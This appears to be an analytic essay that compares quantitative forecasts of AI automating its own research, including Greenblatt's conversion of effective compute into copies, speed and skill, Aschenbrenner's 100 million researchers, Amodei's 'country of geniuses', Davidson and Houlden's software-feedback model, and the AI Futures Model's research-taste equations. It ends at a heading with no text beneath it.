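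Greenblatt thinks rank may be the better guide near the top of the human range, because a standard-deviation scale implies that AI would pass the best people faster than he expects from past progress. Above that range he prefers standard deviations, based on the example of Go. He guesses that the best Go system anyone could now build with 10^25 FLOP would be three to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute past the point where AI first beat the best player, and he thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. If each order of magnitude improves rank 20-fold, matching that player would take about seven orders, so the example counts against the rank scale only if the system's true lead is smaller than that.

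Neither scale measures how useful the extra skill would be. Greenblatt thinks the human range probably ends seven to nine standard deviations above the median, and the AI researchers in his estimate end up nearly 12 above the median. Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, he expects large returns to extra skill at first, but he considers it plausible that they start to diminish steeply a little beyond the human range.

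Which quantity contributes most to faster research depends on the scale used for quality. With the exponents from Davidson and Houlden's simple calculation, the 3.8-fold gain in speed makes software progress about twice as fast, and the 729-fold gain in copies makes it about seven times as fast. For skill, AI 2027's survey gives a factor of 3.25 for going from the median to the best research taste at a company, a gap that Greenblatt puts at about three standard deviations. A gain of 7.2 standard deviations would then make research 17 times faster, more than twice the effect of copies. On the rank scale, the gain is only about three standard deviations, which would make research a little over 3 times faster, less than half the effect of copies. This calculation extends an eight-person survey far beyond the people it asked about, but with any similar factor, the largest contributor would still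 depend on the scale.

### Evidence for one standard deviation per tenfold gain

Greenblatt's simplest evidence comes from exams. He converts the percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into standard deviations and finds that GPT-4 was better by 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. He estimates that matching GPT-3.5 would have taken 10 to 30 times less compute than GPT-4 used, so the gain is about 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude. But these are standard deviations among students and applicants, and the exams test knowledge and short problems rather than research.

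He also compares three OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, on the programming contest site Codeforces and the AIME, an American mathematics competition. He judges each model to be about one standard deviation better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar ratio plausible between o1-preview and o1.

The Codeforces gains were less even than that. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI put o1-preview at the 62nd percentile of human competitors, o1 at the 89th and an early version of o3 at the 99.8th. On a bell curve, the steps are 0.9 and 1.65 standard deviations, which average about 1.3. The size of the steps also depends on which people the models are compared with. OpenAI gave o1 a rating of 1673, which is almost at the 93rd percentile in a table of all rated Codeforces users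 in *CodeElo* (2025). Using that table's percentiles, the first step grows from 0.9 to 1.1 standard deviations.

This comparison has two further problems. First, the tenfold increase was in compute for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for solving them. If that was a small part of all training, total compute rose by much less than tenfold, and the gain per order of magnitude was larger than the comparison suggests. On the other hand, much of the practice was on programming and mathematics, so the gain in other skills may have been smaller. Second, quality depends partly on how much compute a model uses when it answers. OpenAI raised a version of o1 from the 93rd to the 98th percentile, or by about 0.6 standard deviations, just by generating many solutions and selecting among them.

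Go suggests a faster rate. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counts this as a gain of 1.9 standard deviations for a little less than three times the compute, or about four per order of magnitude. But comparing two points in one run is a poor substitute for comparing two separate, well-designed runs. The final, larger version seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels, and Greenblatt thinks the rate might be closer to one standard deviation per order of magnitude if the system couldn't search through possible moves while playing. He settles on an estimate of two to four standard deviations per order of magnitude.

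Comparisons of human brain size and IQ, which Davidson also used, give estimates of two to six. Greenblatt gives them little weight, but they are part of why his estimate is 1.2 rather than 1.0.

As a cross-check, Greenblatt supposes that the first year after full automation brings five years of progress at the earlier pace, and that AI took two years at that earlier pace to go from the level of the median employee of an AI company to that of the best few. Five years of progress would then cover that gap 2.5 times, a gain of 7.5 standard deviations, which is close to the 7.2 from his main method. The agreement depends on the two-year figure, which he made up for the example. In another of his examples, crossing the gap takes three years of progress at the earlier pace, and the gain falls to five standard deviations.

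### Later evidence

AI models are starting to outscore all the people they are compared with on tests. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken its virology test. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done so. A percentile can show that a model has passed the best expert in the sample, but not by how many standard deviations. The rate above the human range, which matters most for Greenblatt's example, is therefore still an extrapolation.

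The other half of the conversion, effective compute, is also hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates how much the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year. The estimates range from a 2-fold to a 400-fold reduction, with a median of about 10-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. If skill rose by one standard deviation over a year of such progress, the rate would be 1.0 standard deviations per order of magnitude of effective compute at the median estimate, 3.3 at the 2-fold estimate and 0.4 at the 400-fold estimate.

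*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) questions whether a single measure of progress should be converted into both labour and ability at fixed rates. It estimates separate returns for efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do) and capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). The returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and each has to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Either could be below 1, since both estimates are uncertain, but the return for efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

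If that is right, the supply of AI labour is more likely to hold research back than the range of tasks AI can do. Greenblatt's rates may give too many copies for a given gain in skill. The comparison is loose, because capability in this model stops at what people can do, while Greenblatt's scales start near the level of the best people and go up.

### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

Two widely read scenarios from 2024 also give figures for copies, speed and skill. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects about 100 million automated researchers. He explains his calculation in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He assumes that a company will have tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing $1 an hour. At GPT-4 Turbo's price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, they would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He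 assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so this equals roughly 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed rate of human thought. AI 2027's compute forecast uses ten words a second, or about 800 tokens a minute. That rate would cut the 100 million to about 12 million. Aschenbrenner also assumes that AI able to do research will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did. He defends this by noting that GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release.

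For speed, he uses an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that a company can replace k³ copies with one copy that is k² times faster. Starting at five times human speed, with k at about 5, he gets 1 million copies at about 100 times human speed. This seems to count the initial speed twice. The 100 million are human-equivalents, so if each copy already works five times as fast as a person, there are only 20 million copies to trade, and the trade would leave about 200,000.

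He then expects 100 million researchers at 100 times human speed soon afterwards, because they would first work on making themselves faster. His evidence is that Gemini 1.5 Flash, released a year after the original GPT-4, was about ten times faster with similar reasoning scores. That gain went into speed and lower cost, whereas Greenblatt expects most of each gain to go into copies and skill. At Greenblatt's rate of a 1.25-fold speedup per order of magnitude of effective compute, going from 5 to 100 times human speed would take 13 orders of magnitude.

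Aschenbrenner asserts how good the copies would be. He asks readers to imagine 100 million automated versions of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability* makes a different point about Radford, that no number of first-year computer science students could replace him.

The pace of progress is also mostly a judgement. Aschenbrenner thinks a million times more research effort would make algorithmic progress at least ten times faster. Davidson and Houlden's exponent for extra copies would make it about 60 times faster. A tenfold speedup would compress a decade's gain of five orders of magnitude into a year. Aschenbrenner describes the resulting gain in ability as similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. At Greenblatt's rate, the gain would be six standard deviations.

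### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It consists of millions of copies of an AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei derives only the speed figure. He notes that AI systems can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Larger models tend to be slower and more powerful chips faster, and he observes that the two effects have roughly cancelled out so far. The figure measures how fast AI handles text, and he adds that the physical world or other software may slow AI down. The number of copies is based on reusing the model's training chips to run it. He says this number matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027, but he doesn't show the calculation.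 He includes the level of skill in his definition of powerful AI, so the essay doesn't try to show how AI would reach it.

Amodei's argument depends less on these numbers than Aschenbrenner's does. Amodei wrote about what such AI could do for medicine, the economy and other fields over five to ten years, and he expected AI's help in building better AI to have a smaller effect than readers might imagine.

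By January 2026, Amodei gave the feedback loop a larger role. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats the definition but writes that AI is already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that AI might build its own successors without human help in as little as one to two years. He also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses. He says that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but gives this country only ten cognitive actions for every human one and doesn't explain the difference.

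## Forethought's model and its conversion of speed and quality into copies

Greenblatt divides each gain in effective compute among copies, speed and skill. Davidson and Houlden's August 2025 model instead expresses every software improvement as a number of extra copies and calculates how fast that number would grow. They conclude that AI improving its own software would probably (about 60%) produce at least three years of AI progress in one year, with about a 20% chance of at least ten years' progress.

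The model begins when AI takes over all the research at an AI company. From then on the company's computing power stays fixed, and people never slow the work down, even to check that new systems are safe.

### The starting workforce

The model starts with 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher. Each system thinks 30 times faster than a person but is no more capable than the researcher it replaces. A company with 1,000 researchers therefore gets 30,000 AI researchers and 900 times as much labour. This workforce is considerably weaker than AI 2027's superhuman AI researchers, each of which matches the company's best researcher. Davidson and Houlden think that person is worth far more than 30 average researchers.

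The starting point is partly a matter of choice, since AI could automate research with hardly any increase in labour or with an enormous one. If the model started at a tenfold increase, progress would accelerate slowly at first, and the company would probably add chips during that time, which the model does not include. If it started at a 100,000-fold increase, much of the intelligence explosion would already be over.

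A rough hardware calculation gives a number close to 900. Davidson and Houlden put the human brain's computation at 10^15 FLOP per second. If an AI researcher needs about that much, and the company's chips perform 10^21 FLOP per second, the chips can do the work of a million people, or 1,000 for each human researcher.

### The initial speed-up

In the simple version of the model, having 30 times as many copies makes software progress 2.8 times faster (30^0.3), and thinking 30 times faster multiplies that by 5.5 (30^0.5), so progress is about 15 times faster overall. The result depends heavily on how the 900-fold increase is divided between speed and copies. Software would improve 7.7 times faster with 900 copies per researcher at human speed, and 30 times faster with one copy per researcher at 900 times human speed.

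Davidson and Houlden compare the figure of 15 with several other estimates. The interviews with five researchers imply a speed-up of 10 if they estimate it directly and 28 if they estimate each source of it separately. AI 2027's poll about working with less compute gives 21, and its itemised estimates give 5 for the superhuman coder and 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden also mention a thought experiment in which Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much an AI company would slow down if it had a thirtieth as many researchers and each thought 30 times more slowly. Anyone who expects a large slowdown should also expect a large gain from the opposite change.

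Most of these estimates are above 8, the median that Davidson and Houlden choose. They set it low because weaker AI systems would have made some of the easier improvements before the model starts. Their range runs from 2 to 32 and gives equal weight to each doubling, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

### One unit for later gains

Speed has its own exponent only in this first step. After that, any improvement worth as much as doubling the number of copies counts as one doubling of software, whether it makes AI faster, more capable or able to run on less compute.

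By that definition, doubling speed should count as about 1.7 doublings of software, because with the exponents above, doubling speed makes progress 41% faster, while doubling the number of copies makes progress 23% faster. But the model doesn't track how much of each later gain goes into speed.

The unit also affects how fast software seems to be improving today. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run. They shorten it again to three months because more efficient training also lets a company train a more capable model, which they consider more useful than twice as many copies.

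### How the estimate of r gets from 1.4 to 1.2

Whether progress accelerates after the initial speed-up depends on r, the returns to software research. Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research input, and then make five adjustments. The last column of the table leaves out the adjustment for better capability and keeps the others in proportion.

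| Step | r | r without the capability adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable (× 2) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Improvements after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 | 2.0 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing (× 0.75) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Researchers can't move to larger hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Returns get worse before full automation (× 0.7) | 1.2 | 0.6 |

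When training efficiency doubles, a company can train a more capable model, using twice the effective compute. Small machine learning experiments suggest this is worth as much as 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2. Half a doubling comes from the model needing less compute to run, and the other one and a half from its doing more useful work with the same compute.

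Companies also improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came from such work. The multiplier of 1.45 for these improvements is a judgement that allows for them running out if the underlying model stays the same.

**Experiment compute.** Growing compute helped produce the historical gains by letting researchers run more experiments. If experiment compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, the model's exponents would imply halving r once compute stopped growing, which would make the final estimate 0.8. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter because they think the most valuable experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies can't run many more such experiments than before. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch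 AI, consider a correction of about a factor of three, which would bring all their own central estimates below 1.

Some past progress came from finding algorithms that work well at hardware scales nobody had been able to use before. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden use an OpenAI estimate that holds capability fixed. In that estimate, efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months, compared with every nine months in Epoch AI's estimate.

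Later evidence makes this adjustment more important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress in software comes from using a few such designs at larger scales, a company with a fixed stock of chips can't repeat that progress. But the article also notes that some estimates of r for language models assume software efficiency grows only threefold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, which would roughly double those estimates.

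**Worsening returns.** Davidson and Houlden expect software to improve by about three more orders of magnitude before AI takes over research. They put the limits of software about ten orders of magnitude away and assume that r falls steadily to zero over that distance, so r would be about 30% lower than it is now when AI takes over.

### Without the credit for better capability

If software gains are given no extra weight for making AI more capable, r is about 0.6 and progress slows after the initial speed-up. Acceleration is still possible, because Davidson and Houlden let r range from a third of their median to three times their median. The chance that r starts above 1 falls from 58% with their median of 1.2 to 27% with a median of 0.6 and an equally wide range.

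Davidson and Houlden seem to reach a different conclusion in an appendix that counts only gains in the efficiency of running AI. They again start with an r of 1.4, but reduce it to about 1 because improvements in training efficiency don't reduce the compute needed to run models by the same factor. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for other savings, such as using smaller models for easy steps. They conclude that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even if AI doesn't become more capable.

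But the appendix leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which together multiply r by about 0.3. Including them would reduce the appendix's range to between 0.3 and 0.6. So at the middle of Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, acceleration does depend on AI researchers getting better at research.

Measuring progress in equivalent copies makes it easy to miss how much of the gain comes from quality. A millionfold gain in effective compute is about 20 doublings. Each counts as two doublings of software, so in the model the gain is equivalent to a trillion times as many copies. As an illustration, Davidson and Houlden borrow Greenblatt's conversion, in which the same gain provides about 1,000 times as many actual copies, each thinking four times faster and much more capable. The copies account for 10 of the 40 doublings and the extra speed for about 3 more. The remaining 27, about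 two thirds of the total, have to come from quality.

In an online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, Davidson agreed that better quality would probably drive most of the progress. He expected a company to have so many copies by then that doubling their number would help less than it does today.

### Doubling times and the limits of software

The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. At the median speed-up, the first takes an eighth of three months, or about 11 days. Each later doubling time comes from the one before:

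next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

p is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of copies doubles. Its median is 0.3, which is the labour exponent of 0.5 multiplied by the parallelization penalty of 0.6. Each doubling takes 14% less time than the last if r is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, and 37% more if r is 0.4, the bottom.

After every doubling, the simulation subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limits of software. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress then begins to slow. If it starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for nearly three quarters of the way.

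Davidson and Houlden estimate that distance as 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency. They start by comparing how efficiently AI and people learn. If training the first AI to automate research takes 10^28 FLOP, and 30 years of human learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, AI would need to improve by four orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as people do. Their range for this gap is two to six orders of magnitude.

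Davidson and Houlden then guess how much more efficiently than humans software could learn. The largest gain might come from more data. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion seconds of experience in 30 years, far less data than developers would use to train a language model of that size. They estimate that more data could improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might multiply efficiency by another 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints by another 3 to 100. With smaller gains from other sources, the total is 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They lower the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap and 14 seems extremely high.

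A reader asked why better learning algorithms should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson replied that he had asked various people to guess the size of such gains, and that a much wider range would be reasonable. Raising the top of the range from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude hardly changes the chance of three years of progress in one year, but it raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year by about ten percentage points.

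### Results

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent AI progress and growing compute the other half. They hold compute constant in their model, so matching three years of recent AI progress takes six years' worth of recent software progress.

The table compares their results with a simpler calculation in which software keeps improving at its initial pace and never reaches a limit.

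| Progress | Chance in the model | Chance if the initial pace continues |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The results for a whole year are almost the same in both columns. Making three years of progress in one requires software to improve six times faster than it does now, and Davidson and Houlden give an initial speed-up of that size a 60% chance, before r has any effect. In the full model, runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down. The four-month results depend much more on acceleration, and ten years of progress in four months is impossible without it.

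AI 2027's forecast is near the fast end of this range. Davidson and Houlden calculate that it implies about six years of progress in eight months and ten years in 13 months, and that their own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress.

Real companies would also keep adding chips. Davidson estimated that tripling compute would make progress two to three times faster, so ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve. He expected little further progress in the rest of the year, because progress slows quickly once r falls below 1.

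### Retraining and gradual automation

The main model assumes that companies benefit from better software without spending more time training new models as progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden test this assumption in a variant where the length of training has to halve each time the pace of progress doubles. The company uses one doubling of software to shorten training, so if the pace would have doubled after five doublings of software, it now takes six. The adjustment also works in reverse, so training can take longer as progress slows. With retraining, the chance of three years of progress in one year is 57%, compared with 56% in the run without it, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year is 19% instead of 17%.

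Another variant introduces automation gradually. AI first makes software progress 10% faster, and over five years the boost grows to a factor of between 2 and 32. The chance that one year brings ten years of progress rises from 17% to 32%, while the chance that it brings three years of progress rises only from 56% to 59%. These increases may seem surprising, because AI would find many of the easy improvements before the boost reached its full size.

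The increase comes from other changes to the model. Because the simulation starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden leave out the final reduction in r, which raises its median to 1.7, and put the limits of software three orders of magnitude further away. Davidson said that with the original values, gradual automation makes takeoff slower. Davidson and Houlden describe both variants as consistent with their main conclusion, but a 17% chance of ten years of progress in one year is substantially different from a 32% chance.

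### What speed, copies and quality each contribute

The table below shows how long progress would take without each advantage. It uses the simple speed-up estimate of 15, which can be divided into speed and copies, unlike the median of 8. It holds r constant at 1.2, except in the row that doesn't count the extra benefit of better capability, where r is 0.6. That row also starts from a recent software doubling time of six months instead of three, so a year of progress consists of fewer doublings.

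| Change | 3 years of AI progress | 10 years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 5 months |
| No extra copies at the start | 9 months | 15 months |
| No extra speed at the start | 18 months | 2.5 years |
| No extra credit for capability | 11 months | 56 years |
| No extra speed or copies at the start | 4 years | 7 years |

Removing the initial speed causes the longest delay in reaching three years of progress. For ten years of progress, removing the credit for capability causes a far longer delay, because each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since r would also fall in the other rows as software approached its limits. But the order of importance resembles the one in AI 2027, where speed matters most in the early stages and quality in the later ones.

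### How much better researchers are worth

The capability adjustment therefore has a large effect on the forecast and is one of the hardest parts to estimate. One reader objected that AI might soon become so intelligent that no number of people could do the same research, in which case no number of copies would be equivalent.

Davidson replied that the conversion only needs to work for small improvements. Perhaps no number of average researchers can match a genius, but some number can match a researcher who is slightly better than average. If that small improvement makes progress 1.5 times faster, the model assumes that the next one does too, and so on up to the genius and beyond. He acknowledged that it is unrealistic to assume both that quality is interchangeable with copies and that extra copies never stop helping. He hopes the errors roughly cancel out, which they will if each improvement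 in quality helps as much as the last.

Davidson also calculated that, with his values, a tenfold increase in effective training compute should make research about four times faster. He made a separate estimate from AI 2027's survey, in which a company of the best researchers was 6.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. At Greenblatt's conversion rate, closing that gap takes about 2.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute, so each tenfold increase makes research only 2.2 times faster.

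Using 2.2 in the chain of adjustments would lower r from 1.2 to between 0.7 and 1, depending on whether gains in runtime efficiency count separately. Davidson said he might have given quality too much weight. But 2.2 could be too low, since Greenblatt assumes that part of each gain goes into copies and speed. Davidson also suggested that comparing the very best researcher with the tenth best might show larger returns, because the best person in the world can find ideas that everyone else has missed.

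Kokotajlo and Lifland think the model gives quality too little weight, because newer algorithms can reach abilities that older ones might never have reached. In their example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. They think a factor of 2 is too small for such gains. The factor would have to be nearly 7 to produce their r of about 4, given Davidson and Houlden's other adjustments.

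Ho and Whitfill point out that measuring intelligence directly could raise or lower r. More intelligent AI might be far more useful for research than extra copies, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so using it to measure the output of research would lower r. There is little data on how much research a given gain in intelligence is worth.

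The AI Futures Project also objects to using parallel workers as the unit. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) calls them a "much less natural unit" than the quality of research taste, which it expects to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. Estimating taste directly made the group's forecast less aggressive, because taste turned out to improve more slowly with effective compute than the group's earlier r of 4 had implied.

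## The AI Futures Model and its separate treatment of coding and research taste

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 forecast in December 2025, gives research taste its own equation instead of converting it into extra workers. Coding has separate equations and affects only how quickly the company gets through experiments.

The model simulates a leading AI company in three stages, using the same equations throughout. In the first stage, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace the company's entire coding staff using 5% of its compute. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, and the stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves beyond the best human researchers and continues towards artificial superintelligence.

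### From coding tasks to experiments

The simulation starts from effective compute, E, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, S. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as E rises. For each task, the amount of labour is

labour on a task = H + e × A

where H is human labour, A is the computing power that the company uses to automate the task, and e is how much work AI does per unit of that computing power. AI can't do the task at all until E reaches the level it requires. After that, e keeps rising, so later models do more of the task on the same chips.

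The model then combines all the tasks into total coding labour, L, with the same kind of bottleneck as in Davidson's first model and *GATE*. If AI does half the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises the total only 2.8-fold. At 90% the limit is about 32-fold, and at 99% it is 1,000-fold.

The remaining equations are:

N = L^λ

X = (a × C^(ζρ) + (1 − a) × N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

- N is serial coding labour, meaning how much faster the same coding team would have to work to get the same result.
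- λ is the parallelization penalty, about 0.5.
- X is experiment throughput, or how quickly the company gets through experiments.
- C is experiment compute, and ζ (zeta) is its own penalty, 0.65.
- ρ (rho) sets how well coding and compute can replace each other. Its median is −0.155, which makes them slightly complementary.
- a is the weight of experiment compute relative to coding.
- T is research taste.
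- β is how quickly improvements get harder to find.

### No parameter for serial speed

None of these equations includes the speed of a single copy. The model counts only how much coding AI does per unit of compute, so 30 copies at human speed add as much labour as one copy at 30 times human speed. The parallelization penalty λ then applies in both cases, reducing 30 times the labour to 5.5 times the serial labour, even if the whole increase came from faster thinking. Davidson and Houlden's calculation of the initial speed-up, by contrast, exempts speed from the parallelization penalty.

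The main coding milestone also no longer includes a speed requirement. AI 2027's superhuman coder had to meet requirements for speed and number of copies, whereas the Automated Coder only has to match the existing staff. When the model was released, Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to think more about serial speed bottlenecks, since the model assumes that experiment compute will be the constraint.

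### Why extra coding stops helping

Because ρ is negative, the coding term in the equation for X shrinks towards zero as coding labour grows, and experiment compute then limits the pace. The model's 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times, so the size of the speedup is very uncertain.

The table uses a limit of 20, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and keeps taste and experiment compute fixed.

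| Increase in coding labour | Increase in serial labour | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.1 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 3.9 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 6.1 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 20 times |

The gains from more coding start to slow early, but their limit is very far away. A million times as much coding achieves less than a third of the possible gain. With the same values, cutting experiment compute to a tenth would slow research to 38% of its original speed, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for AI 2027.

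Research taste multiplies the whole of X, so doubling it doubles the speed of research, however scarce compute is. In this example, doubling taste helps about as much as a hundredfold increase in coding labour.

### How the model measures taste

The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, which means the latter gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the model assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5.

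In the AI Futures Model, AI's research taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average after those replacements. The company's taste therefore improves slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and it equals the AI's taste once AI surpasses the best researcher.

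With Lifland's median parameters from December 2025, doubling effective compute improves AI's research taste by 19%. A tenfold increase improves it by 77%, or about 1.35 standard deviations. Greenblatt estimates that the same increase improves professional skill in general by 1.2 standard deviations. The similarity is only weak evidence for either estimate, because both are based largely on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various tests and games.

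As in AI 2027, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best researcher has to be twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. If the best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, with 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, the AI needs 3.7², or about 14, times the best researcher's taste. At Lifland's rate, reaching that level takes about 4.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond the superhuman AI researcher, assuming taste has no upper limit.

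### The taste-only singularity

Suppose AI does all the research, the company gets no more chips and better coding no longer helps. Only better research taste can then speed up progress. The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where each doubling of AI's contribution to research still takes less time than the last.

Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Since training compute is fixed, effective compute rises only through software, and taste is proportional to S^m. Dividing the equation for dS/dt by S gives the growth rate of software:

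growth rate of S = T × X / S^β

If X is constant, this is proportional to S^(m−β). Software progress speeds up if m is larger than β, so that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If m is smaller, progress slows even though AI researchers keep getting better. The ratio m/β plays the same role as r, the returns to software research, in Davidson and Houlden's model.

AI's contribution is the progress multiplier, which this model calls uplift. It rises in proportion to taste, so software has to double 1/m times for uplift to double once. Over that period the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1−β/m), and the next doubling of uplift takes

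2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the last. Lifland's medians are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. The result is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and the median case has no taste-only singularity. The ratio m/β is 0.79, compared with the 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden use for r.

The two medians are close, and both are very uncertain. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters, taste improves fast enough for a singularity. In 17%, each doubling takes at most 0.7 times as long as the last, which is roughly what the AI 2027 forecast assumed.

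### Growing compute keeps takeoff going

A run without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence quickly, because the company in the model can keep adding chips. More training compute produces AI with better taste, and more experiment compute allows more experiments. With Lifland's medians, doubling both would raise taste by 19% and, if coding is already abundant, experiment throughput by up to 57%. Software would then improve up to 1.9 times as fast.

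In half of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, superintelligence arrives within about five years of the Automated Coder. It arrives in less than three years in 43% of them and in less than one year in 26%. Lifland raises these chances to 60% and 30% in his overall forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. His overall median for the time between the two milestones is about two years, and Kokotajlo's is about a year and a half.

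### Why the median takeoff is slower than in AI 2027

Three quantities determine whether taste alone can sustain acceleration: how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, how quickly AI moves up that scale, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI 2027 already estimated the gap between the best and median researchers explicitly, and the new model's estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find is fairly aggressive. Most of the difference between the two forecasts therefore comes from how quickly AI's taste improves, which AI 2027 never estimated directly. AI 2027 derived its returns to research from a guess about how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, whereas the new model uses past rates of progress.

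The new model's median takeoff is slower than AI 2027's, but the model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median. The chance of a taste-only singularity is also 38%, but that is a separate result. Growing compute makes very slow takeoffs less likely.

Fast takeoffs tend to come early. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than AI 2027's, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because the team assumed that coding and research taste improve quickly or slowly together.

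The date of the superhuman coder also moved back, from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's median parameters. About two of these five years come from AI helping less before that point, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns. Another year comes from adding experiment compute as an input, one from slower growth in the company's compute and staff, and one from revised parameters, mostly about how coding ability improves.

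### What the time to superintelligence depends on

The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is most sensitive to the taste slope, which is how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute. Several other parameters can stretch it beyond six and a half years:

- how far AI has to improve beyond the best researchers before it matches the top experts in every other field
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
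- how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median
- how much research slows with a tenth of the experiment compute
- how fast research would go with unlimited coding
- how good the Automated Coder's taste is when it arrives.

Four of these seven, including the slope, concern how good AI is or has to become, and two concern the trade-off between coding and compute. The penalty on parallel coding isn't on the list. The date of the Automated Coder, by contrast, depends mostly on assumptions about METR's time horizons. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, measures the length, in human working time, of the coding tasks AI can complete at a given success rate. The December model extrapolates this trend to estimate how much effective compute is needed to fully automate coding. It doesn't use the trend after AI can do all the coding.

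### Objections to the taste scale

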